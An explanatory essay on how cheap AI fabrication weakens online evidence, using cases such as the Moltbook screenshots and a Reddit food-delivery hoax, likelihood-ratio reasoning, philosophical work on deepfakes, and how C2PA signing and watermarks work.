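# Trust in online claims about AI when content can be fabricated, and the turn to in-person and hard-to-fake evidence

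## What counts as evidence online and what has become cheap to fake

People learn much of what they know about artificial intelligence (AI) from posts, articles and videos online, and AI models can now produce versions of these that look like records of real events. Suppose a reader sees a screenshot on social media in which several AI programs seem to be planning a secret language. The reader has to decide what, if anything, the screenshot is evidence of.

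Screenshots that appeared to come from Moltbook spread widely in the last days of January 2026. Moltbook was a Reddit-like forum where only AI agents (programs that run on a language model and can act by themselves, for example by posting) were supposed to write, while humans looked on. Some news sites took the screenshots as a sign that machines were conspiring out of human sight. Kahn reported in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026) that a researcher had looked into the most viral ones. Two came from human accounts that were marketing AI messaging apps, and a third showed a post that did not exist. Nobody could have learned this without searching for the original posts and the accounts behind the screenshots.

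### Five kinds of claim

Online claims about AI fall roughly into five kinds, which differ in the evidence that usually comes with them.

1. What a system did. The evidence is a screenshot or a transcript, as with the Moltbook pictures.

2. What a system can do. Here people offer test scores, demonstrations and, in mathematics, proofs. In June 2026 users of Reddit and X made up a model called "Le Chaton Fat", credited it to the French company Mistral, and drew charts in which it crushed the models of OpenAI and Anthropic. It was a running joke, as The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals* explains, but Lellouche (2026), in *Le Chaton Fat*, counted it among the most discussed subjects of that weekend on X. The sequel is awkward for anyone who had learned to ignore Mistral's giant cat: in October the company launched a real model and nicknamed it "le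 Chonk", as Maier recounts in *Le Chonk on the Scales* (2026). Video demonstrations need the same care. Fact-checkers at Lead Stories, in *Prebunk* (2026), found that many viral clips of robots fighting in arenas were AI-made.

3. What happens inside a company. The evidence is a leak, or the offer of one. On 17 September 2026 someone on a criminal forum advertised Mistral's source code for sale, and within a day the company denied any intrusion, according to Baba Aissa (2026), in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*. That left outsiders with an anonymous seller's word against the word of a company that had an obvious interest in denying it.

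4. What people think. Comments, likes, followings and personal stories all serve as evidence here. A French AI researcher announced on X that she was leaving Mistral for Anthropic, and blamed French taxes and bureaucracy. A former minister, Laurent Wauquiez, shared the post. She seems never to have existed. Statement's *The Perfect Story That Never Happened*, an opinion piece and so not the firmest of sources, notes that the account was new, that no trace of her career turned up anywhere, and that the account later disappeared.

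5. What a named person said. In June 2026 an account on X published an image of a supposed post by President Trump. The text was a stock error notice about an unavailable "API service", which hinted that software writes his posts. Lead Stories (2026) established that his account had posted no such thing.

### Say-so, recordings and documents

Testimony is a person's say-so, and a listener believes it because of who says it. Recordings came to carry more weight than testimony because the viewer doesn't seem to have to depend on anyone. Someone who watches a video can notice things the person filming missed, and can compare the video with what witnesses later say. The philosopher Regina Rini argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that recordings regulate testimony, since speakers who know that a recording may exist have reason to be careful. Courts take a similar view, and the review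 *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* remarks that video is often considered the gold standard of proof.

A camera gives a true picture only if its designers, operators and maintainers do their work properly. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023) concludes that anyone who believes a photograph is relying on all these people and on the habits of their trades. This seems right, but relying on them is different from taking one stranger's word, and for most of the last century it was safer.

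Much of what passes for a recording online is closer to testimony. A screenshot of a conversation is a picture of text, which anyone can type. Readers who cannot rerun a test believe a chart of its scores because of who published it.

An internal memo persuades people partly because forging one used to take a lot of work. In early January 2026, an anonymous Reddit user who claimed to be a software engineer accused an unnamed food delivery company of using an algorithm to give its drivers a "desperation score" and of withholding well-paid orders from the neediest. *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* (Jones, 2026) reports that the post drew 86,000 upvotes and that some news outlets gave it credence. The reporter Casey Newton asked the user for proof, as he recounts in Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*. The user sent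 him a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge and, the next morning, an 18-page technical paper full of charts and formulas, with "Confidential" on every page. Google's Gemini model had generated the badge, and the paper was nonsense, though it fooled Newton at first. He writes that for most of his career, such a document would have seemed credible largely because it would have taken so long to put together.

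### Four ways a record can mislead

The badge and the paper are fabricated content, meaning content made to pass as a record of something that did not happen or as the words of someone who did not say them. Fabrication does not require AI. Much of what AI models produce, called synthetic content here, is not fabricated because it is not presented as a record.

A record can also be altered. *Scientific American* gives an invented example, set in 2030, in *The new forensic science of proving what's real*. Police download a video of a murder in an alley. The alley and the gunman are real, but a forger has put another man's face over the gunman's.

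Other records are genuine but circulate with a false description. In 2017 researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to bargain over books, hats and balls, and the bots drifted into a shorthand that looked like gibberish. The transcripts were real, but they spread around the world with a false story that Facebook had shut the bots down in fright. Kahn explains that the researchers had only adjusted the set-up, because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people. Many viral comments on Moltbook were also mislabelled, since they came from people posing as bots, according to an MIT Technology Review article that Schneier quotes in *On Moltbook* (2026).

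Finally, a record may be genuine but staged. The Daily Dot reported that one X user published screenshots showing how he had directed his bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". The bot did post the plan, but this isn't evidence that it would have done so unprompted, which is what would have made the post interesting. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, told Fortune (2026) that Moltbook was probably a mix of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics chosen by a human.

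Inspecting a file can at best expose fabrication and alteration. A mislabelled or staged record may be an unaltered file, so the evidence against it has to come from elsewhere. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found such evidence in the timing of posts. Moltbook's agents ran on a schedule that woke them every four hours or more, so an agent acting alone should post at fairly even intervals, while human intervention would make the intervals less regular. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean, and counted a result below 0.5 as autonomous and one above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest unclear. None of the six viral episodes Li examined began with a clearly autonomous agent.

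Uneven timing can have other causes, such as unreliable hosting, and Li's other signs of human involvement did not match it. Better evidence comes from a 44-hour Moltbook outage, after which owners had to log their agents in again by hand. Accounts with uneven timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9% overall, as one would expect if people were operating them.

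### Hashes, signatures and odds

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing one pixel of a video produces a completely different code. In the imagined murder case, the police print the video's hash on a sworn statement, and the defence's expert computes it again from the copy on the drive. If the codes match, both sides have the same file, but the video could still be fake.

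A valid digital signature shows that the person or device controlling a particular secret key signed that exact file. The signer keeps the secret key, in effect a very long number, and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the secret key and the file's hash to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the file, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly make one that does.

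*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for checking images and video, stresses that a valid signed record can support an account of how a file was handled without establishing that the event it shows occurred. The forger in the murder story exploits this gap by playing the doctored video on a screen and filming the screen with a phone that signs its recordings, so the new recording carries a valid signature.

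The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence bears on a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. It fits into a simple rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds on a claim before the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. If the odds that it rained overnight are 1 to 4, and a wet street is eight times as probable after rain as after a dry night, seeing a wet street multiplies the odds by 8, to 8 to 4, or 2 to 1. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

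The rule shows how evidence weakens when it becomes easier to fabricate. Suppose an anonymous accusation has prior odds of 1 to 20, and half of all genuine insiders would back it up with a long technical paper (these numbers are only illustrative). When such a paper took weeks to write, perhaps one hoaxer in 200 would have bothered. The ratio was then 100, and the paper raised the odds to 5 to 1 in favour. If one hoaxer in four can now produce the same paper, the ratio drops to 2 and the odds only reach 1 to 10. Hard-to-fake evidence keeps its high ratio because it is much harder to produce if the claim is false than if it is true.

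Ratios multiply in this simple way only when the pieces of evidence are independent. The badge and paper Newton received came from the same man, so the second added much less to the first than it seemed to. Evidence outside the man's control settled the matter. Google puts a watermark, a hidden signal that software can detect, into images that Gemini makes, and Gemini reported that Google AI had made or edited most or all of the badge. A former engineer at a ridesharing company read the paper and found mistakes. When asked for any current or former coworker who could help explain the paper, the man replied "Not really", an answer more likely to come from a hoaxer than from an engineer.

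### Older fakes, and what changed

People faked photographs long before AI. In the 1870s the Paris photographer Eugène Appert sold pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government. He photographed the locations, posed actors, pasted on the heads of real Communards and painted in smoke and blood. According to a Cardiff University essay that describes his method, the series seems to have convinced much of the French public. American newspapers routinely retouched photographs in the 1880s and 1890s, and in 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody fakes". In the 1920s and 1930s the *New York Evening Graphic* illustrated scandals with collages of actors and stock portraits, which it presented as genuine.

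According to the historian Andie Tucher, whose work the essay draws on, faking in the late nineteenth century led photographers to debate what was permissible, and the rules and professional identity of photojournalism grew out of that debate. The precedent is encouraging, though photographers could be shamed by their peers, and people who post anonymously have no such peers.

In 2004 the American television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast allegations about George W. Bush's service in the Texas Air National Guard based on documents that turned out to be forged. Two days before the final vote in France's 2017 presidential election, Russian military intelligence leaked emails about Emmanuel Macron's campaign. According to Platformer, some were authentic, which made the fake ones more believable.

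Each time one kind of record became easy to fake, people could rely on another. After Photoshop made photos easy to fake, they turned to audio and video. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) quotes Rini: "We're falling down one ledge at a time". She was worried because she could not see what people would turn to after video.

Fakes have since become cheaper and faster to make, and people can make more of them. As late as January 2023, the Cardiff essay called political deepfakes (AI-made videos of real people) a damp squib. It noted that the most convincing deepfakes, a series featuring a false Tom Cruise, needed a skilled impersonator and considerable resources. Three years later, Newton said his fake badge took seconds to make and the paper took minutes. Chatbot makers have not prevented this use. In August 2026, Sood's *AI chatbots will happily create fake news articles* reported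 on tests in which the leading chatbots still wrote convincing false news stories.

On Moltbook, Li found four accounts that had produced 32% of all comments, acting within fractions of a second of one another. Their share of activity fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened, so a site's operators can stop this kind of flood if they choose to. But Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter on digital deception, told Newton that fabulists can now slow reporters down with material credible enough to need a proper review, which takes time away from real leads.

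People have proposed three competing responses to this problem. The most sweeping is to stop treating online content as evidence and believe only what you witness in person or what would be very hard to fake. Supporters of signed provenance want cameras, editing programs and AI models to attach a signed record of origin to whatever they produce, under an open standard such as C2PA, so that anyone can check where a file came from. Others want readers to focus more on the source than the file, and to rely on people and institutions with a record of accuracy and a reputation to lose.

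## The case for believing only what is witnessed in person or hard to fake

The argument for discounting online content has five steps.

1. Evidence is worth only as much as it would cost to fake.
2. For most online content, that cost has collapsed.
3. Readers cannot separate real content from fabricated content case by case.
4. Online content should therefore barely change what anyone believes.
5. Trust should pass to what people witness for themselves, and to evidence that would still be costly to fake.

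The argument requires both that fakes are easy to make and that readers cannot spot them, because fakes would do little harm if either claim were false. It also requires that evidence is worth more when it is harder to fake.

Popular writers usually reach this conclusion with a shorter argument. The researcher Juergen Nittner II calls his version the "LOL WUT Theory". Schneier, who writes about computer security, quoted a summary of it in March 2026 and thought it mostly right. In this theory, AI becomes accessible enough for anyone to use, and then good enough that people cannot reliably tell what is fake. The crisis comes when ordinary people realise that "there's nothing online they can trust", after which the internet is useful only for entertainment. According to the summary, this point was close but not yet reached. In September a commenter on Schneier's blog, posting under Nittner's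 name, complained that his feeds were filling with material that was increasingly hard to tell from reality.

In *The Pre-AI Timestamp*, Danjou writes that he knows the rock band Coldplay is real because he remembers it from before AI could have invented it. If a new band appears in 2030, its songs, interviews and social media accounts might all come from software, and he could only be sure it was real by seeing it on stage himself. He could not rely on a report from an online friend, who might also be an AI, or on the band's popularity once bots can outnumber people. Physical presence would remain good evidence at least until humanoid robots can pass for people. Danjou admits that he has no solution.

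Neither version explains why fakes that are easy to make should reduce trust in a genuine, unaltered record. Philosophers have worked on that question in some detail.

### How fakes weaken genuine records

Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, uses a theory of signals that he takes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A signal R carries the information that S if R is more probable when S is true than when S is false. The larger the following fraction, the more information the signal carries:

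P(R | S) / P(R | not-S)

This is the likelihood ratio under another name, with P(R | S) standing for the probability of R if S is true.

Fallis compares deepfakes to harmless snakes that look like venomous ones. Some king snakes, which have no venom, have bright bands much like those of the venomous coral snake. As Harris (2022) explains the analogy in *Real Fakes*, the bands are a less reliable sign of danger to predators where both snakes live, because some harmless snakes have them too. Likewise, deepfake tools make it more probable that a video of a politician taking a bribe will appear when he took none. This makes every such video weaker evidence, including the real ones.

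In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) give the example of a video of a politician committing a crime, which might have been 90% likely to be true before deepfakes but only 50% afterwards. How much evidence the video still provides depends on how likely the viewer thought guilt was before seeing it. Its strength as evidence is the ratio of how likely it would be to appear if the politician were guilty to how likely it would be if they were innocent. For a viewer who thought guilt and innocence equally likely, this ratio has dropped from 9 to just 1, so the video is no longer evidence either way. For a viewer who put the odds of guilt at 1 to 9, it has dropped from 81 to 9, so the video is still good evidence even though it could well be fake.

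The measure also depends on the observer. A predator that can tell the two snakes apart still learns as much from the bands as it did before. Similarly, an engineer may learn something from a document that is uninformative to a journalist.

The harder evidence is to fake, the fewer people will bother to fake it. Atencia-Linares and Artiga use biology to explain what keeps signals reliable. A peacock's tail takes a lot of energy to grow and makes the bird easier to catch, so a weak peacock cannot sustain a good one. But a signal can be easy to send and still reliable, as long as faking it is harder than sending it honestly. For example, many animals colour themselves with pigments that their immune systems also need, so a sickly animal has little to spare for colouring.

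This suggests that the value of evidence depends on how much more effort it takes a liar to produce than an honest person. A real engineer who leaks a report only has to copy a file. A hoaxer used to have to write the report, but with AI, faking one takes almost as little effort as copying a real one.

Shared interests and the threat of punishment can also keep signals honest. Chicks and their parents both want hungry chicks to eat, so begging is usually honest. Rhesus monkeys harass a monkey that finds food and fails to call. A friend's text message saying that she has arrived would be easy to fake, but it is good evidence because she has no reason to lie and would have to answer for it later. So the general rule that evidence is only as good as it is hard to fake is too strong. It works best for anonymous strangers who might gain by deceiving, which covers much of the internet but not all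 of it.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga conclude that deepfakes do not seriously threaten photography and video as a whole. They argued partly that a convincing deepfake was still hard to make in 2022, when it required a graphics processor, skill in editing and dubbing, considerable time and a large stock of footage. That argument is much weaker now. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Ferrara (2026) describes fakery as close to a commodity, which people without special skills can produce with prompts, templates and ready-made services, trying again until a version looks right for its audience. The argument about shared interests holds up better, since most people who post a holiday photograph still want their friends to see the real beach.

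### What recordings do for testimony

Fallis's measure applies to one video at a time, whereas Rini considers what recordings do for everything else people say. She calls recordings an "epistemic backstop".

Sometimes a recording exposes a lie directly, which Rini calls acute correction. President Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until he had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. He resigned within weeks. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied harassing a reporter, and she released a recording from her phone. He replied that he couldn't identify the voice, since "I can only hear my voice through my own body", but he too had to resign.

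Rini thinks passive regulation, the care speakers take because a recording may exist, matters more. In May 2017 President Trump hinted that he might have tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired. A month later he admitted he had none. Many observers found Comey more believable because he must have known when he gave his account that tapes might emerge.

Both effects depend on people believing recordings. Rini expects a series of "backstop crises", public disputes in which someone dismisses a damaging recording as a deepfake and nobody can settle whether it is one. After enough of these, she argues, a recording might have no more authority than a painting, and be only as reliable as its maker's reputation. Fallis made much the same point to Axios in 2019, saying that once deepfakes were cheap and easy to make, videos would be "no more evidential, no more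 probative, than a drawing".

People would also stop using a second recording to settle disputes. In 2016 Corey Lewandowski, Trump's campaign manager, was accused of grabbing a reporter's arm. The campaign replied that more than 100 cameras and reporters had been present and none had captured it. Reporters then found two videos, shot from different angles, that showed him doing it. The videos were convincing partly because nobody could have faked two matching ones so quickly. If anyone could, a second video would add little to the first unless it clearly came from someone else.

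*Deepfakes, Public Announcements, and Political Mobilization* (Hyska, 2023) distinguishes showing from telling. When Herod shows Salome the severed head of John the Baptist, she can see that John is dead without trusting Herod. If he had only told her, she would have had to take his word for it. Video has let people show things to strangers far away, but if viewers must first trust the sender not to have fabricated the video, sending it is just another way of telling. Hyska notes that deepfakes do not threaten showing in person, so the person in front of Danjou's stage doesn't need to trust the band's publicist.

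She worries about people who cannot all be in the same place. Videos of police misconduct helped build the Movement for Black Lives because they persuaded people who had no prior reason to trust the organisers. A movement that could show evidence only in person would find it harder to reach such people.

Rini does not conclude that people should believe only what they see for themselves. She rejects the view that people should never have relied so heavily on recordings, calling it "an implausibly Spartan epistemology" that would often deprive them of valuable information. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, argues that even her fears about recordings are overdone, given how much social norms support recordings.

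### Sorting case by case

The argument also depends on readers being unable to pick out the fakes. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* cites research in which people did no better than chance at telling deepfakes from real videos and overestimated their ability to do so. Detection software can also give conflicting results. The Verge ran the Reddit post about the food delivery company's "desperation score" through several AI detectors and chatbots. Five rated it as likely AI-generated, two rated it as human-written, and ChatGPT gave no verdict either way, according to Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam*. A reader who tried only one tool could have got either answer. Even a correct answer would have been weak evidence about whether the accusation was true, since a real insider might use a chatbot to tidy up an accusation or disguise a writing style.

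Some philosophers argue that a viewer who correctly believes what a real video shows may still not know that it is true. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* (2021) adapts an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Barnaby looks out of a train window and admires a barn. The barn is real, but most of the others nearby are façades, and he couldn't have told the difference. Most epistemologists deny that he knows he is looking at a barn, because his belief could easily have been false. Someone who watches a genuine video in a feed full of undetectable deepfakes is in the same position.

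This seems to support the argument less strongly than the likelihood ratio does. People without philosophical training are more inclined to say that Barnaby knows, and the example does not specify how many façades there have to be. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* considers the reply that a viewer is unlikely to meet a sophisticated deepfake. On the theory of knowledge it examines, a low chance of error is not enough for knowledge, just as the holder of a lottery ticket does not know that it will lose. But a reader deciding whether to act on a video probably cares more about the odds than about whether the belief counts as knowledge.

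### The whistleblower's document

The hoax that Newton investigated in January 2026, and describes in Platformer, shows how the odds can change. The accusation came from a new Reddit account called "Trowaway_whistleblow", and a screenshot of it on X drew more than 36 million views. Newton messaged the user his contact details for Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and got a reply nine minutes later.

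1. The user said that he wanted to stay anonymous, and that most of the other news organisations in touch with him had asked for too much personal information. Newton promised to protect him but said he had to verify who he was.
2. The user offered a photograph of his employee badge with the name blurred. This was the Uber Eats badge that Gemini had made.
3. Newton asked for other evidence. The user said he was afraid of getting caught, but a few minutes later he agreed to see what he could find.
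4. The next morning he sent the 18-page document, "AllocNet-T: High-Dimensional Temporal Supply State Modeling". It carried the date 14 October 2024 and the name of an Uber research group. Besides the "desperation score", it supported every other accusation in the post, including some that had no obvious place in a technical paper. Near the end came a proposal to listen through drivers' phones for crying or arguments and adjust their pay offers accordingly.
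5. The user added pressure. He said that other reporters had the document and asked when Newton would publish.
6. Newton's request for a coworker got nowhere, and Gemini found the watermark in the badge.
7. Newton asked for the user's name and a LinkedIn profile. "Thats ok. Bye," the user wrote, and within hours he had deleted his Signal account.

Newton could not have caught the hoaxer by reading the document closely, because he lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense. There were smaller clues, such as spelling mistakes in the user's messages that did not appear in his polished post. But Newton mostly asked for things that an insider could supply easily and a hoaxer could not, such as a coworker's name, which a real engineer could send in one message. These requests are not conclusive, since a frightened whistleblower might also refuse to name himself or involve a colleague,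 and the watermark was much stronger evidence. They will also become less useful. Ferrara warns that AI can also manufacture "credible witnesses", accounts that look consistent over time and across platforms.

We can illustrate the document's effect on belief with made-up numbers. Suppose that before the user sends anything, the odds that he is a true insider are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and that a true insider would produce such a document 30% of the time. The result then depends on how often a hoaxer would produce one.

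| Probability that a hoaxer produces the document | Likelihood ratio | Odds that he is an insider | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (slow and difficult to fake) | 0.30 / 0.01 = 30 | 7.5 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.25 (takes minutes to fake) | 0.30 / 0.25 = 1.2 | 0.3 to 1 | 23% |

Nothing in the document has to change for the result to fall from 88% to 23%, and nor do the habits of real insiders.

If hoaxers instead produced such documents with probability 0.60, twice as often as insiders, the ratio would be 0.5, and the document would lower the probability to 11%. This is plausible because genuine leakers worry about getting caught and may have access to only part of the story, while a hoaxer with a chatbot can supply whatever a reporter asks for by the next morning. A file that confirms every accusation may therefore deserve less belief than an incomplete one.

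When documents are easy to fake, this one gives the reader no information about whether the accusation is true. The ratio is 1, so a reader who started at 20% stays at 20% rather than dropping to zero. Discovering that the document was fabricated is further evidence. It counts heavily against the man who sent it, but it is much weaker evidence about whether any delivery company scores its drivers by desperation. Newton found the story plausible partly because of the industry's real record, including DoorDash's theft of drivers' tips and a secret Uber system for evading law enforcement.

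The companies' denials did not settle that question either. Uber Eats and DoorDash both said that the post was not about them and that they did nothing of the kind. Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026) reported that Elizabeth Jarvis-Shean, DoorDash's chief corporate affairs officer, called the alleged conduct "antithetical to how DoorDash operates". Most guilty companies would say the same thing as an innocent one, so the statement has a likelihood ratio not far above 1. Meanwhile the accusation lingered. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* pointed out that The Verge's report on the hoax linked to an earlier item where The Verge still asked readers which company they thought the post was about.

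### When ignoring everything is rational

Ferrara extends this reasoning from one document to whole societies, which he says "may rationally discount digital evidence altogether" as synthetic media becomes ubiquitous. Courts, banks, newspapers and election officials built their procedures when certain proofs were hard to fabricate and therefore informative. Easy fabrication simultaneously weakens four things they have relied on: recognising a face or voice, paperwork that looks real, time to review the important items, and rebuttals that reach the same people as the falsehood.

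A live conversation used to be a good check, because a forger could not prepare for every question. Ferrara describes a fraud in Hong Kong in early 2024 in which an employee authorised large transfers after joining what looked like a confidential video meeting with senior colleagues. The fraudsters had assembled the meeting from publicly available video and voice material. Cases like this explain why people who want to rely on a meeting increasingly want it to be in person.

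Ferrara is describing a danger and does not recommend giving up on digital evidence. If people stop accepting it by default, everyone has to spend more time and money establishing what happened, a burden he calls an "epistemic tax". He wants institutions to redesign their procedures and build better records of where content comes from.

His claim that blanket discounting may be rational also needs a condition, because how much doubt is rational depends on how bad a mistake would be, as well as on how many fakes there are. The biology of signals offers an example. If some flowers only look as if they contain pollen, an insect that cannot tell them apart may still do best to visit them all, even if most are fakes, provided that a wasted visit matters little and a missed meal matters a lot. If the fakes are carnivorous, a few may be enough to make every visit a mistake. For a reader, believing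 in a band that does not exist is like a wasted visit, while sending money to a false colleague is closer to visiting a carnivorous flower.

### A strict version and a graded one

In the strict version of this response, people disregard online content and believe only what they have witnessed or what nobody could have forged. Danjou's rule for new bands comes close to this. The philosopher Sven Bernecker set a milder precedent when he proposed "news abstinence" as a response to fake news. As Harris describes it, people would consume less news and avoid certain sources and topics altogether. Harris objects that knowledge requires belief, so anyone who hesitates to form beliefs from online content also gives up chances to know things.

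The strict version has more merit than this objection suggests. Checking takes time, and most people lose little by having no opinion about a viral post. Flatly refusing to consider such posts is also hard to exploit, because a hoaxer cannot wear down someone who never looks at the evidence. A person who knows little about AI tools might well do better with a crude rule than a subtle one.

The strict version wrongly treats every online item as if its ratio were exactly 1. Even the easily faked document in the example above had a ratio of 1.2. Ten independent items of that strength would multiply to about 6, enough to raise a probability of 20% to about 61%. But one person with a chatbot can make all ten, and then together they may be little stronger as evidence than a single item. So anyone who wants to use weak evidence has to find out whether it comes from separate people.

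The graded version ranks evidence by how much harder it would be to produce if the claim were false. An anonymous screenshot belongs near the bottom, and a confidential-looking document from a stranger now belongs there too. Accounts from several people who do not know one another, and whom the reader can contact independently, rank higher. Attending the event oneself ranks higher still, as does a machine-checked proof for the few claims that allow one. Danjou's memory of Coldplay also has a place in this ranking. A record from before AI is as strong as it was then, because nobody could have used today's tools to make it. But a forger can put an old date on a new file, so the date has to come from something the forger does not control, such as a library's printed copy.

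Such a ranking changes over time. Hyska observes that people in every period have treated some means of communication as nearly unforgeable, such as a letter's wax seal, the video clip and the blockchain packet. In 2019 Axios suggested that 3D video might be the next backstop, because it was still difficult and expensive to counterfeit. Anyone who follows the graded version has to keep updating their estimates of what is hard to fake, which is difficult even for someone like Newton, who covers technology companies for a living.

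## The case for signed records and marked AI content

Supporters of signed provenance accept that a record loses value as it becomes easier to fake. They think signing records and marking AI-generated content can together make some online content hard to fake again.

The idea is older than today's AI models. About fifteen years ago, the human rights group WITNESS and the developers of the Guardian Project began building tools for taking trustworthy pictures and video. Gregory (2026), who works at WITNESS, recalls in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that people were dismissing real footage from places like Syria as fake. The groups' main aim was to defend true records against denial rather than to catch forgeries. Gregory adds that they talked to many large technology companies, including Apple in about 2016, but were too early.

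Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, reached a similar view at the end of 2025. In a post that Engadget's *Instagram chief* quotes, he predicted that platforms would get worse at identifying AI content as AI improved. He thought it would be "more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media", and suggested that camera makers sign images at capture. Engadget complained that this leaves the camera industry to solve Meta's problem, and that he gave few details of how it would work at the necessary scale. The complaint about motive is fair, but Mosseri may still be right, because fairly few companies make the world's cameras and phones, while a forger can pick any AI model, including one that leaves no mark. He also advised creators to post raw, unflattering pictures to prove that they are real. That advice is much weaker, because AI models can make unflattering pictures as easily as flattering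 ones.

Microsoft, a co-founder of the C2PA standard, has made the most detailed case in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), which says that a priority must be "certifying reality itself". Young, Vaughan and colleagues argue that only a digital signature on the original file gives trustworthy protection against a claim that it is fake. Software that guesses whether a picture is AI-made cannot do this, they argue, and the errors of the best detectors do the most damage because people trust those detectors most. 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, a Japanese column on wartime disinformation and broadcasting, likewise writes that people once expected signatures to help expose fakes, but the task has turned out to be how to sign what is real.

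### One photograph from camera to reader

C2PA, short for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, refers to both the group and its standard. Suppose a press photographer photographs a protest outside an AI company's office with a camera that supports the standard.

1. Capture. The camera turns the light on its sensor into an image file.
2. Assertions. Software in the camera writes a series of statements about the picture, such as which device took it and when. C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls these statements assertions.
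3. Binding. The software computes a hash of the picture and stores it with the assertions. Nobody can then move the assertions to a different picture without the mismatch showing. The hash leaves out the part of the file where the assertions themselves will go.
4. Signing. The software gathers the assertions into a "claim" and signs it with a secret key. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* describes cameras that keep this key in secure hardware. With the signature comes a certificate, a file in which a recognised authority vouches for the owner of the matching public key. The assertions, claim and signature together make up the manifest, which travels inside the image file.
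5. Editing. A newspaper's picture editor crops the photograph and darkens its corners, an example that comes from the guidance C2PA gives to software makers. The editing program adds a new manifest, with its own hash and signature. This second manifest lists the edits and points back to the original photograph as its "parent".
6. Checking. The reader's software looks for a manifest and verifies the signature. It checks that the signer's certificate appears on a trust list of approved signers. Finally it computes the hash of the picture again and compares the result with the hash in the manifest.

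An AI company can use the same structure. The manifest of a generated video contains a "created" action, with a code meaning that a trained algorithm made it. The standard can therefore be used for both parts of the plan, signing real records and marking AI content.

### What a valid manifest establishes

A valid manifest shows that someone using an approved signer's key signed this picture and these statements, and that neither has changed since. It does not show that the statements are true, or that the scene in the picture is what it seems. Young and colleagues say that how much to trust the content depends on how much one trusts the signer.

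They give the example of an attacker who makes an AI image, removes its manifest and watermark, takes a screen capture, and signs the result with a certificate stolen from someone's device. The new manifest labels the image as a picture taken by a camera. The image passes every step of the reader's check until someone reports the theft and the keepers of the trust list remove the certificate. In a white paper, C2PA (2025) also notes that its specifications define how software must create and verify Content Credentials, but not how companies implement them. Two cameras may both produce valid manifests even if one protects its key poorly.

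Signed records work best against alteration, which breaks the match between picture and hash, and do almost nothing against staging. They can also expose a false description. People often pass off pictures of old disasters as new ones, and a signed date makes this harder. Ordinary cameras already write dates into their files, but anyone can edit those.

Likelihood ratios measure how strongly a signature would support a picture's authenticity even if some fakes were signed too. Suppose, for illustration, that one forger in 1,000 gets a valid camera signature onto a fake. The strength of the evidence then depends on what share of honest photographers sign their pictures.

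| Share of honest photographers who sign | Ratio for finding a signature | Ratio for finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 / 0.001 = 50 | 0.95 / 0.999 = 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.90 / 0.001 = 900 | 0.10 / 0.999 = 0.10 |

When few people sign their pictures, a signature is strong evidence that a picture is genuine, but a missing signature is almost no evidence that it is fake. A reader would be wrong to distrust every unsigned picture. If nearly everyone signed, a missing signature would cut the odds that a picture is genuine to a tenth of what they were. Distrusting unsigned pictures would then be reasonable on average but unfair to a witness whose old phone can't sign them. Young and colleagues expect viewers to become more sceptical of unsigned content as signing spreads, and they mention people who film atrocities without access to signing tools. Widespread signing would therefore harm some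 of the people WITNESS set out to help.

### Marks hidden in pixels and words

Manifests are easy to lose, and social media sites often strip them from uploads. A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. A program called an encoder makes changes too small for people to notice, and a second program, called a decoder, looks for them later.

In a simple textbook watermark, the encoder uses a secret key to generate a pattern of plus ones and minus ones, one for each pixel. It brightens the plus pixels by one step on a 256-level scale and darkens the minus pixels by one step. The decoder regenerates the pattern from the key, multiplies each pixel's brightness (measured from the picture's average) by its plus or minus one, and adds up the results. The positive and negative results roughly cancel in an unmarked picture, but marking adds 1 to the total for every pixel.

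Suppose a picture has a million pixels whose brightness has a standard deviation of 50 steps. Without a watermark, the total will typically be within about 50 × √1,000,000 = 50,000 of zero. The watermark adds 1,000,000, twenty times as much, so the decoder is very unlikely to miss it. If someone crops away half the picture, the mark still adds about fourteen times the typical chance variation, provided the decoder can realign the pattern.

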